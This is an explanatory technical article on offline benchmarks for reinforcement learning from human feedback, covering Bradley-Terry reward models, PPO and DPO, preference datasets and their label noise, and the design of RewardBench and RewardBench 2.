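# Offline benchmarks for reinforcement learning from human feedback

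## Learning rewards and policies from a fixed set of preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a system on records of which of two behaviours people preferred. Researchers use it for tasks where people can recognise the better result but nobody can write down a good scoring rule, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip or answering a question helpfully. Each record, called a preference pair, contains two behaviours, or two answers to one prompt, and a label marking the preferred one. The system being trained is called the policy, and it can be a controller that picks an action in each situation or a language model that writes answers. An offline benchmark for RLHF gives every method the same stored data and compares the results.

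Fixing the data in advance avoids having to keep people on call while a system trains, which is a greater nuisance than paying them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) puts 5,000 labels at about five hours of work, or some $36 at the US minimum wage. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gathered labels during training for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), their program had to pause whenever the labellers fell behind schedule. Safety is another reason, and it matters more outside simulation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points to driving and healthcare, where it is dangerous to let a half-trained policy act and learn from the outcome. A stored dataset also makes an experiment repeatable. In one of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, a contractor strayed from the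 usual labelling schedule, and the learning curve came out irregular. If two methods learn from the same stored dataset, any such irregularities in the labelling are at least the same for both.

Early work was online, with people labelling new behaviour as the system produced it. Several groups had tried this by 2012 on small problems with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. With 700 labels per robot task, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, the scoring rule built into the simulator. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. The fully offline problem dates from *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), in which an expert compares clips from existing recordings and the policy learns from those recordings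 alone, without a simulator. Language researchers reached a similar setup in a different way with *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which trains a language model directly on a stored set of comparisons.

### From pairs to a reward

Most methods assume that a hidden reward lies behind the labels. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two. If option A has reward $R(A)$ and option B has reward $R(B)$, the chance that a person prefers A is

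$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In language work, R is a single score for an answer to a given prompt. In control tasks, the options are short stretches of recorded behaviour called segments (one to two seconds long in Christiano and colleagues' experiments). R is then the sum of the rewards at each step of the segment.

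If the rewards are 1.0 and 0.2, the difference is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people will choose the first option 69% of the time. Rewards of 101.0 and 100.2 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

A reward model is a network that researchers train to supply these scores. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice:

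$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)\big].$$

In the example, the loss is 0.37 when the label favours the first option and 1.17 when it favours the second. If people choose the first option 69% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8, so disagreement among labellers indicates how large the gap is. If labellers never disagree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so their labels don't indicate its size. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless labelling by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and treated a tie as half a vote for each side. *PrefO2O* (October 2026), a robot-learning method, still uses the same formula and loss.

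The model assumes that one scale of quality underlies every choice, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists ways in which people break that assumption. Preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons, and labellers with different tastes do not share a scale. Labels are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues made the four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

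Even perfect preference labels don't determine how rewards compare across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 3 for an answer to one prompt and 1 for an answer to another therefore does not mean that the first answer is better.

### From a reward to a policy

In control tasks, the usual next step is offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only from recorded behaviour. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method, in which the researcher labels every recorded step with the fitted reward model's score and passes the relabelled recordings to an existing offline algorithm. The policy acts in the environment only after training is over.

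Many offline algorithms estimate a value for each action, meaning the total reward likely to follow it. These estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the recorded data, and a policy that picks the action with the highest value will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated. An online learner would try the action, do badly and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot. Offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which means penalising actions the data do not cover. Some keep the policy close to the recorded actions, others lower the value estimates where there is little data, and others apply the penalty inside a learned model of the environment.

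Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a bound that shows how much coverage matters. For their pessimistic algorithm, the shortfall from the best policy grows at most in proportion to

$$H^2\sqrt{C/n},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors and errors of approximation. Here n is the number of recorded runs and H is the number of steps in each. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy reaches a given situation and action and how often the recordings do. Four times as many runs halve the bound. If C is a hundred times larger, the bound is ten times wider. Ren and Xie first derive this for runs that carry a single numerical score, then show that preference pairs give the same dependence up to constants, provided that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The result also assumes that the reward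 model is able to represent the true reward, which nobody can check when the labels come from people.

Language models usually take a different path from reward to policy. Training starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate example answers. That starting model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

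$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer and r the reward model's score. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy could drift to answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on, or settle on a few high-scoring ones.

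Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works towards this objective by trial and error:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so that an answer which the reference policy would hardly ever write loses reward.
3. An update makes the answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the policy moves at once.
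4. The new policy writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

Ziegler and colleagues ran this for two million answers per model.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

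$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, the best policy gives the first answer 69% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.97% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the solution hard to use directly.

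Turned round, however, the equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The two answers in a pair share a prompt and so share $Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the awkward term cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

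$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference policy. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 5, and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. The implied reward gap is 0.8, and the predicted preference is again 69%. The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities had fallen by 2 and by 10, although both answers would then be less likely than before. The probability they lost would have gone to other answers, which may not be in the dataset.

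*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out a related gap between DPO's derivation and its use. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, so measuring it requires fresh samples from the policy. DPO on a stored dataset draws none, whereas PPO draws them at every step.

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO is the best known, and the others mostly change the shape of the loss. In control research, Kang and colleagues similarly train a policy from recordings and preferences together. They argue that a single reward number per step discards information and gives the policy errors to exploit.

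### Three meanings of "offline"

The word covers three restrictions, and a procedure can satisfy one of them without the others.

With fixed labels, nobody labels new data once training has begun. Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" in this sense. Their offline reward model learned only from answers by the original language model, but the policy still generated new answers throughout PPO training. The effect of fixing the labels depended on the task. For summaries of posts in the TL;DR dataset, labellers preferred the policy trained with labels collected throughout training to the offline one 71% of the time. For continuing a story in a positive tone, 5,000 labels collected beforehand worked as well as 5,000 collected during training.

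Fixed behaviour is stricter, since the policy may learn only from stored actions or answers. Offline reinforcement learning meets this condition, and so does DPO on a downloaded dataset. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested what it costs. They gave both versions of an algorithm the same loss function and the same original preference pairs. One version trained on the stored answers, while the other trained on its own new answers, ranked by a model fitted to those pairs. The version that wrote its own answers reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, although no new human judgement had entered. (A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's; the judge here was another preference model, standing in for people.)

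Few benchmarks evaluate policies without interaction, using stored data alone. *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, runs each policy in the simulator and scores the reward it collects on a scale anchored to a random policy and an expert one. Language benchmarks likewise have the finished model write new answers for a judge to compare.

| Procedure | New labels during training | New behaviour during training | New behaviour for the score |
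|---|---|---|---|
| Online preference learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model on fixed pairs, then PPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model on fixed pairs, then offline reinforcement learning | No | No | Usually |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | Usually |
| Reward model scored on held-out pairs | No | No | No |

### What a benchmark can measure

Label prediction takes the fewest resources to measure. It can be measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred option higher. If the task's true reward is available, a benchmark can also compare the learned reward with it, including on behaviour that nobody labelled. A third option is to train a policy and score its behaviour.

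A reward model can rank every pair of outcomes correctly and still lead a policy to the wrong choice. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1.1. Its accuracy on pairs is 100%. Suppose a policy then chooses between getting the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes. The middle outcome is worth 1 under both rewards, but the toss is worth 5 on average under the true reward and 0.55 under the learned one, so a policy that follows the learned reward wrongly chooses the middle outcome.

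A reward that fits the labelled behaviour does not guarantee a good policy, because optimisation moves the policy away from that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested this by training the reward model only on labels from the start of a run. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and volleys went on indefinitely. They concluded that feedback should continue throughout training. The test is probably harsher than many offline benchmarks, because clips from the start of a run show mostly clumsy play, while a stored dataset may also include skilled play.

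Direct alignment shows the same separation within a single model, because the trained policy can also be used to classify which of two answers is preferred. Tang and colleagues found that policies trained on stored answers were better at picking the preferred answer but worse at writing one than policies trained online. The two abilities showed little correlation across their experiments.

A high policy score also need not mean that the reward model learned anything. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found control datasets on which a reward of zero everywhere does about as well as the true one. When humans judge the results, the score itself may also be unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results to human-written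 summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. They warned that when the same labellers provide the training data and evaluate the model, a good result shows only that the model has fitted those labellers' judgements.

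## How preference datasets are collected and labelled

The first step in making a preference dataset is to choose a source of behaviour. In control tasks, researchers usually reuse other people's recordings. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses data from D4RL and from Robomimic, a collection of robot-arm recordings. The quality of the behaviour varies a good deal. D4RL's "medium-replay" sets record what a policy did while it was still learning, and its "medium-expert" sets mix runs by a mediocre policy with runs by an expert. For language models, researchers start with a list of prompts, and people or models write at least two answers to each.

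A bad choice of which pairs to label can mislead a reward model even if every label is right. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a gamble that ends well one time in ten and badly otherwise, and a safe action that always ends neutrally and is better on average. In two of the paper's four example pairs, a lucky gamble beats the safe action. In the third, the safe action beats an unlucky gamble, and the fourth compares a lucky gamble with an unlucky one. Three of the five gambles shown are therefore lucky, and an ordinary reward model fitted to these pairs scores gambling above playing safe. The paper's remedy is to use the unlabelled recordings, which are far more numerous, to estimate how often each outcome follows the action.

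Labellers then choose between the two items in each pair, and in some datasets, including Kim and colleagues', they can also declare a tie. Dataset builders often filter the pairs afterwards, which can make a test easier. If they remove ties and disputed pairs, only the clear-cut ones remain, and any reward model will look more accurate on those.

The last step is to split the pairs into training and test sets. Splitting by prompt, or by recorded run, is safer than splitting by pair. Four answers to one prompt make six possible pairs, and if five of those go into training, the model has already been trained on both answers in the sixth. The test set also needs to be large enough to measure accuracy precisely. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 test pairs, but nearly 10 with only 20.

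### Human labels for control tasks

Later work reuses the small set of human labels that Kim and colleagues released for their control tasks. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) report in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* that every segment is 100 steps long. The replay sets for the hopper (a one-legged robot) and the walker (a two-legged one) have 500 pairs of segments each, and the other sets in their experiments have 100. A hundred pairs contain at most 20,000 recorded steps. D4RL's medium-expert sets for these robots have about two million steps each, so the labellers for those sets saw roughly 1% of the behaviour that the reward model scores.

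The labellers were experts who followed fixed criteria. For the hopper, these were speed and stability, which also increase the simulator's true reward. The true reward is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a method trained on these labels performs. The fixed criteria also make the labels unlike those of a crowdworker with only a vague idea of what "better" means.

The experts' choices and the true reward often disagree. In the hopper replay data, Rajaram and colleagues found a group of segments that the experts preferred despite a low true reward. The experts may have preferred some of these only because the alternative was worse. Others may be mistakes, or the labeller may have noticed something that the reward function doesn't measure. It is impossible to tell which from the labels alone. Uni-RLHF later gathered crowdsourced labels for control tasks.

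### Labels computed from the true reward

Where a simulator has a true reward, a program can label the segments. It adds up the true reward over the steps of each segment and marks the one with the higher total as preferred. A segment with a total of 62 gets the same label when compared with a total of 58 as with a total of 5.

A program can also imitate an unsure labeller by drawing its choice from the Bradley-Terry formula. With reward totals of 62 and 58, the first segment is chosen 98% of the time. If every reward were a tenth as large, it would be chosen only 60% of the time. The amount of disagreement in such a dataset therefore depends on the simulator designer's arbitrary choice of reward scale.

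*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) used scripted labels for Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Scripted labels are attractive because a program can label as many pairs as a researcher wants, and the researcher can change the number of pairs or the error rate without changing anything else.

Scripts that label clips by adding up the true reward leave out other influences on human judgement. Kim and colleagues point out that a labeller watches a clip from start to finish, so an early event can affect how they judge a later one, and a striking moment can outweigh the ordinary ones around it. Gao and colleagues add that people often judge a sequence of actions by its overall outcome. Most reward models for control score each step separately and add up the scores. The scripted labels match this method exactly, so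 a benchmark built on them will tend to overstate how well these models perform.

How much this matters with human labels seems to depend on the task. Kim and colleagues built a reward model that takes earlier steps into account and gives some moments more weight than others. On the hopper replay data, policies trained with it averaged 84.5 on D4RL's scale, where an expert gets 100. Policies trained with an ordinary step-by-step reward model averaged 11.6 from the same human labels, though their scores had a standard deviation of 30 points over eight runs. On the walker replay data, the new and ordinary models were about level, at 71.3 and 72.1 respectively. The new model also used a different kind of network, which could explain part of the hopper gap.

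Some scripts include human-like faults. B-Pref (2021), a benchmark for online preference learning, has simulated labellers that make random mistakes, give more weight to the end of a segment or decline to choose. These scripts are more realistic than ones that only add up rewards, but they make only the mistakes their programmers thought of.

### Four language datasets

No simulator has a true reward for a summary or a conversation, so language datasets take their labels from people or from another model.

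Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") began as a collection of posts with short summaries written by the posters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) turned it into a preference dataset of about 65,000 comparisons, separate from the labels Ziegler and colleagues had collected on the same kind of post. Paid contractors chose between summaries drawn from several versions of the researchers' own models and from the original posters. The contractors agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

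*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, which has about 170,000 pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's language models, which offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, the crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply, which the dataset stores as the rejected one. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

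UltraFeedback, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), uses labels from GPT-4 instead of people. It has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, from a pool of 17 language models, and GPT-4 scored every answer for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The usual pairwise version, UltraFeedback Binarized, pairs the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, picked at random. Because the labels come from scores, they can't be circular, as human preferences sometimes are. But GPT-4 gave all the scores, so there is no second labeller whose scores might reveal its mistakes. If GPT-4 favoured a certain style, that bias affects the whole dataset.

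HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA released in 2025, was labelled by people. It has about 40,000 pairs of model-written answers, covering general questions, programming, science and several languages. Several annotators judged each pair and explained their choice. Their judgements differ enough that *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to merge them into a single reference explanation for each pair.

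All four are still in use. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on TL;DR, UltraFeedback Binarized and one of the helpfulness portions of HH. Lai and colleagues used HelpSteer3 to train and test reward models.

The answers in the older datasets come from models that are several generations old, and a current model might never write anything like them. Wang and colleagues reduced this mismatch on HH and TL;DR by first fine-tuning their models to imitate the preferred answers. The drawback is that training then starts from a model that imitates older models.

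### How label noise limits a test

Suppose that a fraction e of the test labels point the wrong way, at random. A reward model with true accuracy a then agrees with the label in two cases: when it is right and the label is correct, and when it is wrong and so is the label. Its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e \;=\; e + a(1-2e).$$

If the label error rate e is 0.25, a perfect model scores 75% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%. Noise has halved the gap between them from 10 points to 5, so telling them apart takes at least four times as many test pairs.

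Nobody can observe e directly, but agreement between labellers gives a hint. Two labellers who each make independent mistakes at rate e will agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

If two labellers each err independently on 25% of comparisons, they agree on 62.5%, almost exactly the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers. On these assumptions, a perfect reward model would score about 75% on HH. If the researchers made no mistakes, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% and the ceiling would be 63%. Rajaram and colleagues also cite a figure of 25%, but as an observed rate of disagreement among labellers, not error. For two equally careful labellers, that would mean an error rate of about 15% each.

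The ceiling that label errors place on measured accuracy makes a cluster of similar scores hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues used HelpSteer3 to test about 20 language models, from small open models to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges of which answer was better. All scored between 72.5% and 79.9%. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong at random, the models' true accuracy would range from about 88% to almost 100%, and the test could barely measure further improvement in the best ones. If a tenth were wrong, the range would be 78% to 87%, which would leave even the best models plenty of room to improve.

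Random flipping is usually a poor model of human disagreement, because people disagree more about close pairs than about clear ones. If half the pairs in a test are so clear that labellers never err, and the other half are so close that their labels are coin tosses, the overall error rate is 25%. A perfect model then scores 75%, but so does a model that gets the clear pairs right and guesses on the close ones. The random-flipping formula would give the guessing model, whose true accuracy is 75%, a score of 62.5%.

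Bias that labellers share does more damage than random noise, because it can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose labellers wrongly prefer the longer answer in a quarter of the pairs and label the rest correctly. A model with perfect judgement would score 75%, while a model that has learned the same bias would score 100%. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help. When one labeller prefers brevity and another prefers detail, neither is mistaken, so the pair has no single correct label and their disagreement is not noise.

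### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can add noise to a human dataset to see which methods perform worse, though they can't remove the noise already there. Wang and colleagues flipped 0, 20 and 40% of the training labels in HH and TL;DR. They didn't change the evaluation, so the formula for noisy test labels doesn't apply to their results.

They were testing a new loss function, which they applied both to reward models and to DPO. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap in favour of the answer marked as preferred. For an assumed error rate e, and with $c = e/(1-e)$, the loss is

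$$-\log\frac{\exp(\Delta)+c}{\exp(\Delta)+1}.$$

If c is zero, this is the ordinary loss, which has the largest gradient on the pairs that the model ranks most confidently against the label. If c is positive, the gradient on those pairs shrinks towards zero, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong.

Reward models were tested with best-of-N sampling (N = 20). A fine-tuned language model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, and GPT-5 compared the one that the reward model scored highest with the language model's default answer. For DPO, GPT-5 compared the trained policy's answer with that of the fine-tuned model it had started from. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, for 0, 20 and 40% flipped labels.

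| Dataset and base model | Reward model, ordinary loss | Reward model, new loss | DPO, ordinary loss | DPO, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 81.4 / 78.9 / 72.6 | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 |
| HH, Qwen-3-1.7B | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 67.6 / 61.8 / 58.2 | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 | 83.4 / 81.2 / 73.0 |
| TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 82.8 / 83.2 / 77.5 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |
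| TL;DR, Qwen-3-1.7B | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 81.5 / 80.0 / 71.6 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 | 84.6 / 83.0 / 71.3 |

Ordinary DPO dropped 15 to 20 points once 40% of the labels were wrong. In the worst case, the answers that the Qwen reward model selected on HH lost to the default answers more often than they won.

Wang and colleagues left the labels in UltraFeedback unchanged. On this dataset, the new loss raised DPO's win rate from 65.4% to 74.3% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.3% to 60.6% with Qwen-3-8B.

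The flip rates understate how bad the training labels were. As the researchers themselves warn, zero flips does not mean zero noise. If a quarter of HH's labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 20% at random leaves 35% wrong, and flipping 40% leaves 45% wrong, which is not far from coin tossing. (The totals fall short of 45% and 65% because some flips correct a label that was already wrong.)

With unlimited data, randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels wouldn't change which answer a model learns to prefer, since the correct label would still be in the majority. The losses in the table therefore give some indication of how readily each method memorises individual wrong labels when data are limited. Artificial noise is a good way to test this because the researcher knows exactly how much was added.

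Flipping labels on purpose reveals less about how much noise the original labels contained. Wang and colleagues' new loss beat DPO even with no labels flipped, which they take as a sign that it corrects natural noise in the data. The gain may instead come from restraining the policy in general, because IPO, a variant of DPO designed to prevent overfitting, did just as well on unflipped TL;DR labels with Llama (86.5% against 86.3% for the new loss). With 40% of labels flipped, IPO fell to 69.3% and the new loss to 77.2%, while Dr.DPO, another method designed for noisy labels, scored 82.9%.

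In a further test on HH with the Qwen model, Wang and colleagues made the artificial noise somewhat more realistic by flipping a label more often when an already trained reward model gave the two answers similar scores. With an average of 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 56.4% of comparisons and the new loss won 68.0%, compared with 58.2% and 73.0% under uniform flipping. The new loss's advantage therefore fell from 14.8 to 11.6 percentage points. This method imitates errors on close calls but not a bias that all labellers share, and the reward model used to identify the close calls was itself trained on HH's noisy labels.

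To compare GPT-5's verdicts with human ones, three people judged answers to 100 HH prompts from the 40% condition. They put ordinary DPO at 62.6% and the new loss at 67.6%, while GPT-5 put them at 62.0% and 71.0% on the same prompts. Both scored the new loss higher, but 100 prompts are too few to confirm the size of the gap.

In control tasks, the apparent effect of flipped labels depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Rajaram and colleagues flipped 20% of the human labels, leaving ties alone, and trained Kim and colleagues' reward model on the result. For the walker's medium-expert data, the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward dropped from 0.50 to 0.11, but the policy's normalised score barely moved, from 109.7 to 109.4. On the hopper replay data, by contrast, the policy's score was 74.5 with no flips, 86.3 with 10%, 49.8 with 20% and 58.7 with 40%. Some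 of that movement is probably chance, since the standard deviations were 8 to 26 points and more noise surely didn't help the reward model.

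## Testing a learned reward without training a policy

The test of a reward model that needs the least compute is its pairwise accuracy on preference pairs left out of its training data. Random guessing would get 50%.

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. A correct ranking counts the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10, and the same is true of an incorrect ranking. The Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs also depends on the size of the gap. It is about 0.7 for a gap of 0.01 in either direction, close to zero for a correct gap of 10, and 10 for an incorrect gap of 10. The size of the gap also affects PPO.

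### Test splits and separate benchmarks

A test split comes from the same dataset as the training pairs, so it has the same labellers, kinds of prompt and answering language models. It is good for detecting memorisation. A reward model that ranks 95% of its training pairs correctly but only 65% of the test pairs has learned individual labels more than any general rule. A test split can't detect a bias that all the labellers share.

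A separate benchmark changes the prompts, answers and labels together. If its wrong answers are as long and polished as its right ones, a reward model that scores by length will lose accuracy. A low score is harder to interpret, though, because the benchmark's criteria for a better answer may differ from the labellers'.

Until 2024, researchers mostly relied on test splits of older datasets. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) argued that annotator disagreement caps accuracy on sets such as HH and TL;DR at 60 to 70%, and that newer datasets such as UltraFeedback had no test split. Their results show how poorly the older sets distinguished between models. Among the 20 best open models in their table, RM-Mistral-7B had the highest average score across four of the older sets, 75.3%, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B was a point behind. On a set of harder chat questions, ArmoRM ranked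 76.8% of the pairs correctly and RM-Mistral only 58.1%.

Lambert and colleagues also tested policies trained with DPO as reward models. Tülu 2 DPO 7B, trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, scored 97.5% on ordinary chat pairs and 47.7% on the older test sets. The researchers interpret results like this as a failure of DPO models to generalise. Another possible explanation is that the model learned GPT-4's standards well and the people who labelled the older sets had different ones.

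### The first RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The pairs cover chat (358), harder chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431, mostly code and mathematics). Older test sets also count towards the overall score, at half weight.

Some of the chat pairs are easy because they compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Many of the harder ones come from LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the wrong answer is often a fluent reply to a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B ranked 91% of LLMBar's natural pairs correctly, but only 31.3% of the pairs whose wrong answer replied to a similar question. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have been systematically rewarding something in the wrong answers, probably their style.

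A section average can hide which kind of error a reward model makes. On the safety pairs, UltraRM-13b scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests, but it scored the helpful reply higher for 94.8% of harmless questions containing an alarming word. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored the refusal higher for 93% of the dangerous requests, but the helpful reply higher for only 41.6% of the harmless questions. Their section averages, 54.3% and 76.3%, don't show that the first model favored refusals too rarely and the second too often.

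Reward models improved quickly on the benchmark. Starling-RM-34B ranked first in the launch post, *RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which runs the leaderboard. In the paper's later table, it was fifth with 81.4, while ArmoRM led with 89.0 and scored 97.3% on reasoning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page, part of a database of benchmark results, now lists the benchmark as saturated.

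### The design of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people typed to a chatbot and that the WildChat project collected with their consent. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers | Check |
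|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint | Break the constraint | A program, then a person |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Reach another result | Majority vote, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, fully or in part | Comply | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a person |
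| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question | Check of the method, not of each item |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Any incorrect answer | A person |

Factuality was the hardest domain to label, because an error can appear deep inside a long answer. The researchers collected ordinary answers from nine language models, plus answers from models told to make subtle factual mistakes. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers assembled sets of four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The researchers dropped the sets where its choice differed from GPT-4o's label, about 30% of the total. Reward models detected the requested mistakes more easily than natural ones, but using only natural mistakes would have left too few sets.

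To test precise instruction following, the researchers added a constraint to an ordinary question, such as answering without the letter u, and a program checked whether each answer complied. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, a poor answer that followed the constraint might be compared with an excellent one that broke it, and it would be unclear which deserved the higher score. The researchers also removed constraints that would spoil any answer, such as requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

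The maths answers are all natural. Models strong at mathematics each answered five times, and the most common result became the reference answer. A small language model then compared every answer with the reference. The researchers verified every item by hand because even good models grade mathematics unreliably.

Most recent models refuse harmful requests, so the researchers had to get wrong answers for the safety domain from older models, deliberately unguarded models, and models they had prompted not to refuse. Malik and colleagues describe the right answer in this domain as the one that declines, so a reward model that favoured refusals indiscriminately would do well on it. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including 250 harmless questions that a model should answer.

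In the focus domain, the wrong answers are responses to a version of the prompt that a language model slightly rewrote. For instance, one prompt is about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and its wrong answers discuss the bombings' effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion.

Using answers from 20 models also reduces a bias that Malik and colleagues found, in which reward models tend to give slightly higher scores to text by the language model they were built on. If one model had written all the right answers, reward models built on it would have had an advantage.

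### Picking one answer out of four

A reward model gets credit for an item only if the right answer outscores all three wrong ones. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Suppose a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly. If the three comparisons were independent, its chance of winning all of them would be

$$0.9^3 = 0.729.$$

The three comparisons are not independent, because each uses the right answer's score. If the model underrates the right answer, it is likely to lose several comparisons at once. For a model that guesses at random, multiplying the three win probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, but the right answer actually gets the highest of the four scores 25% of the time.

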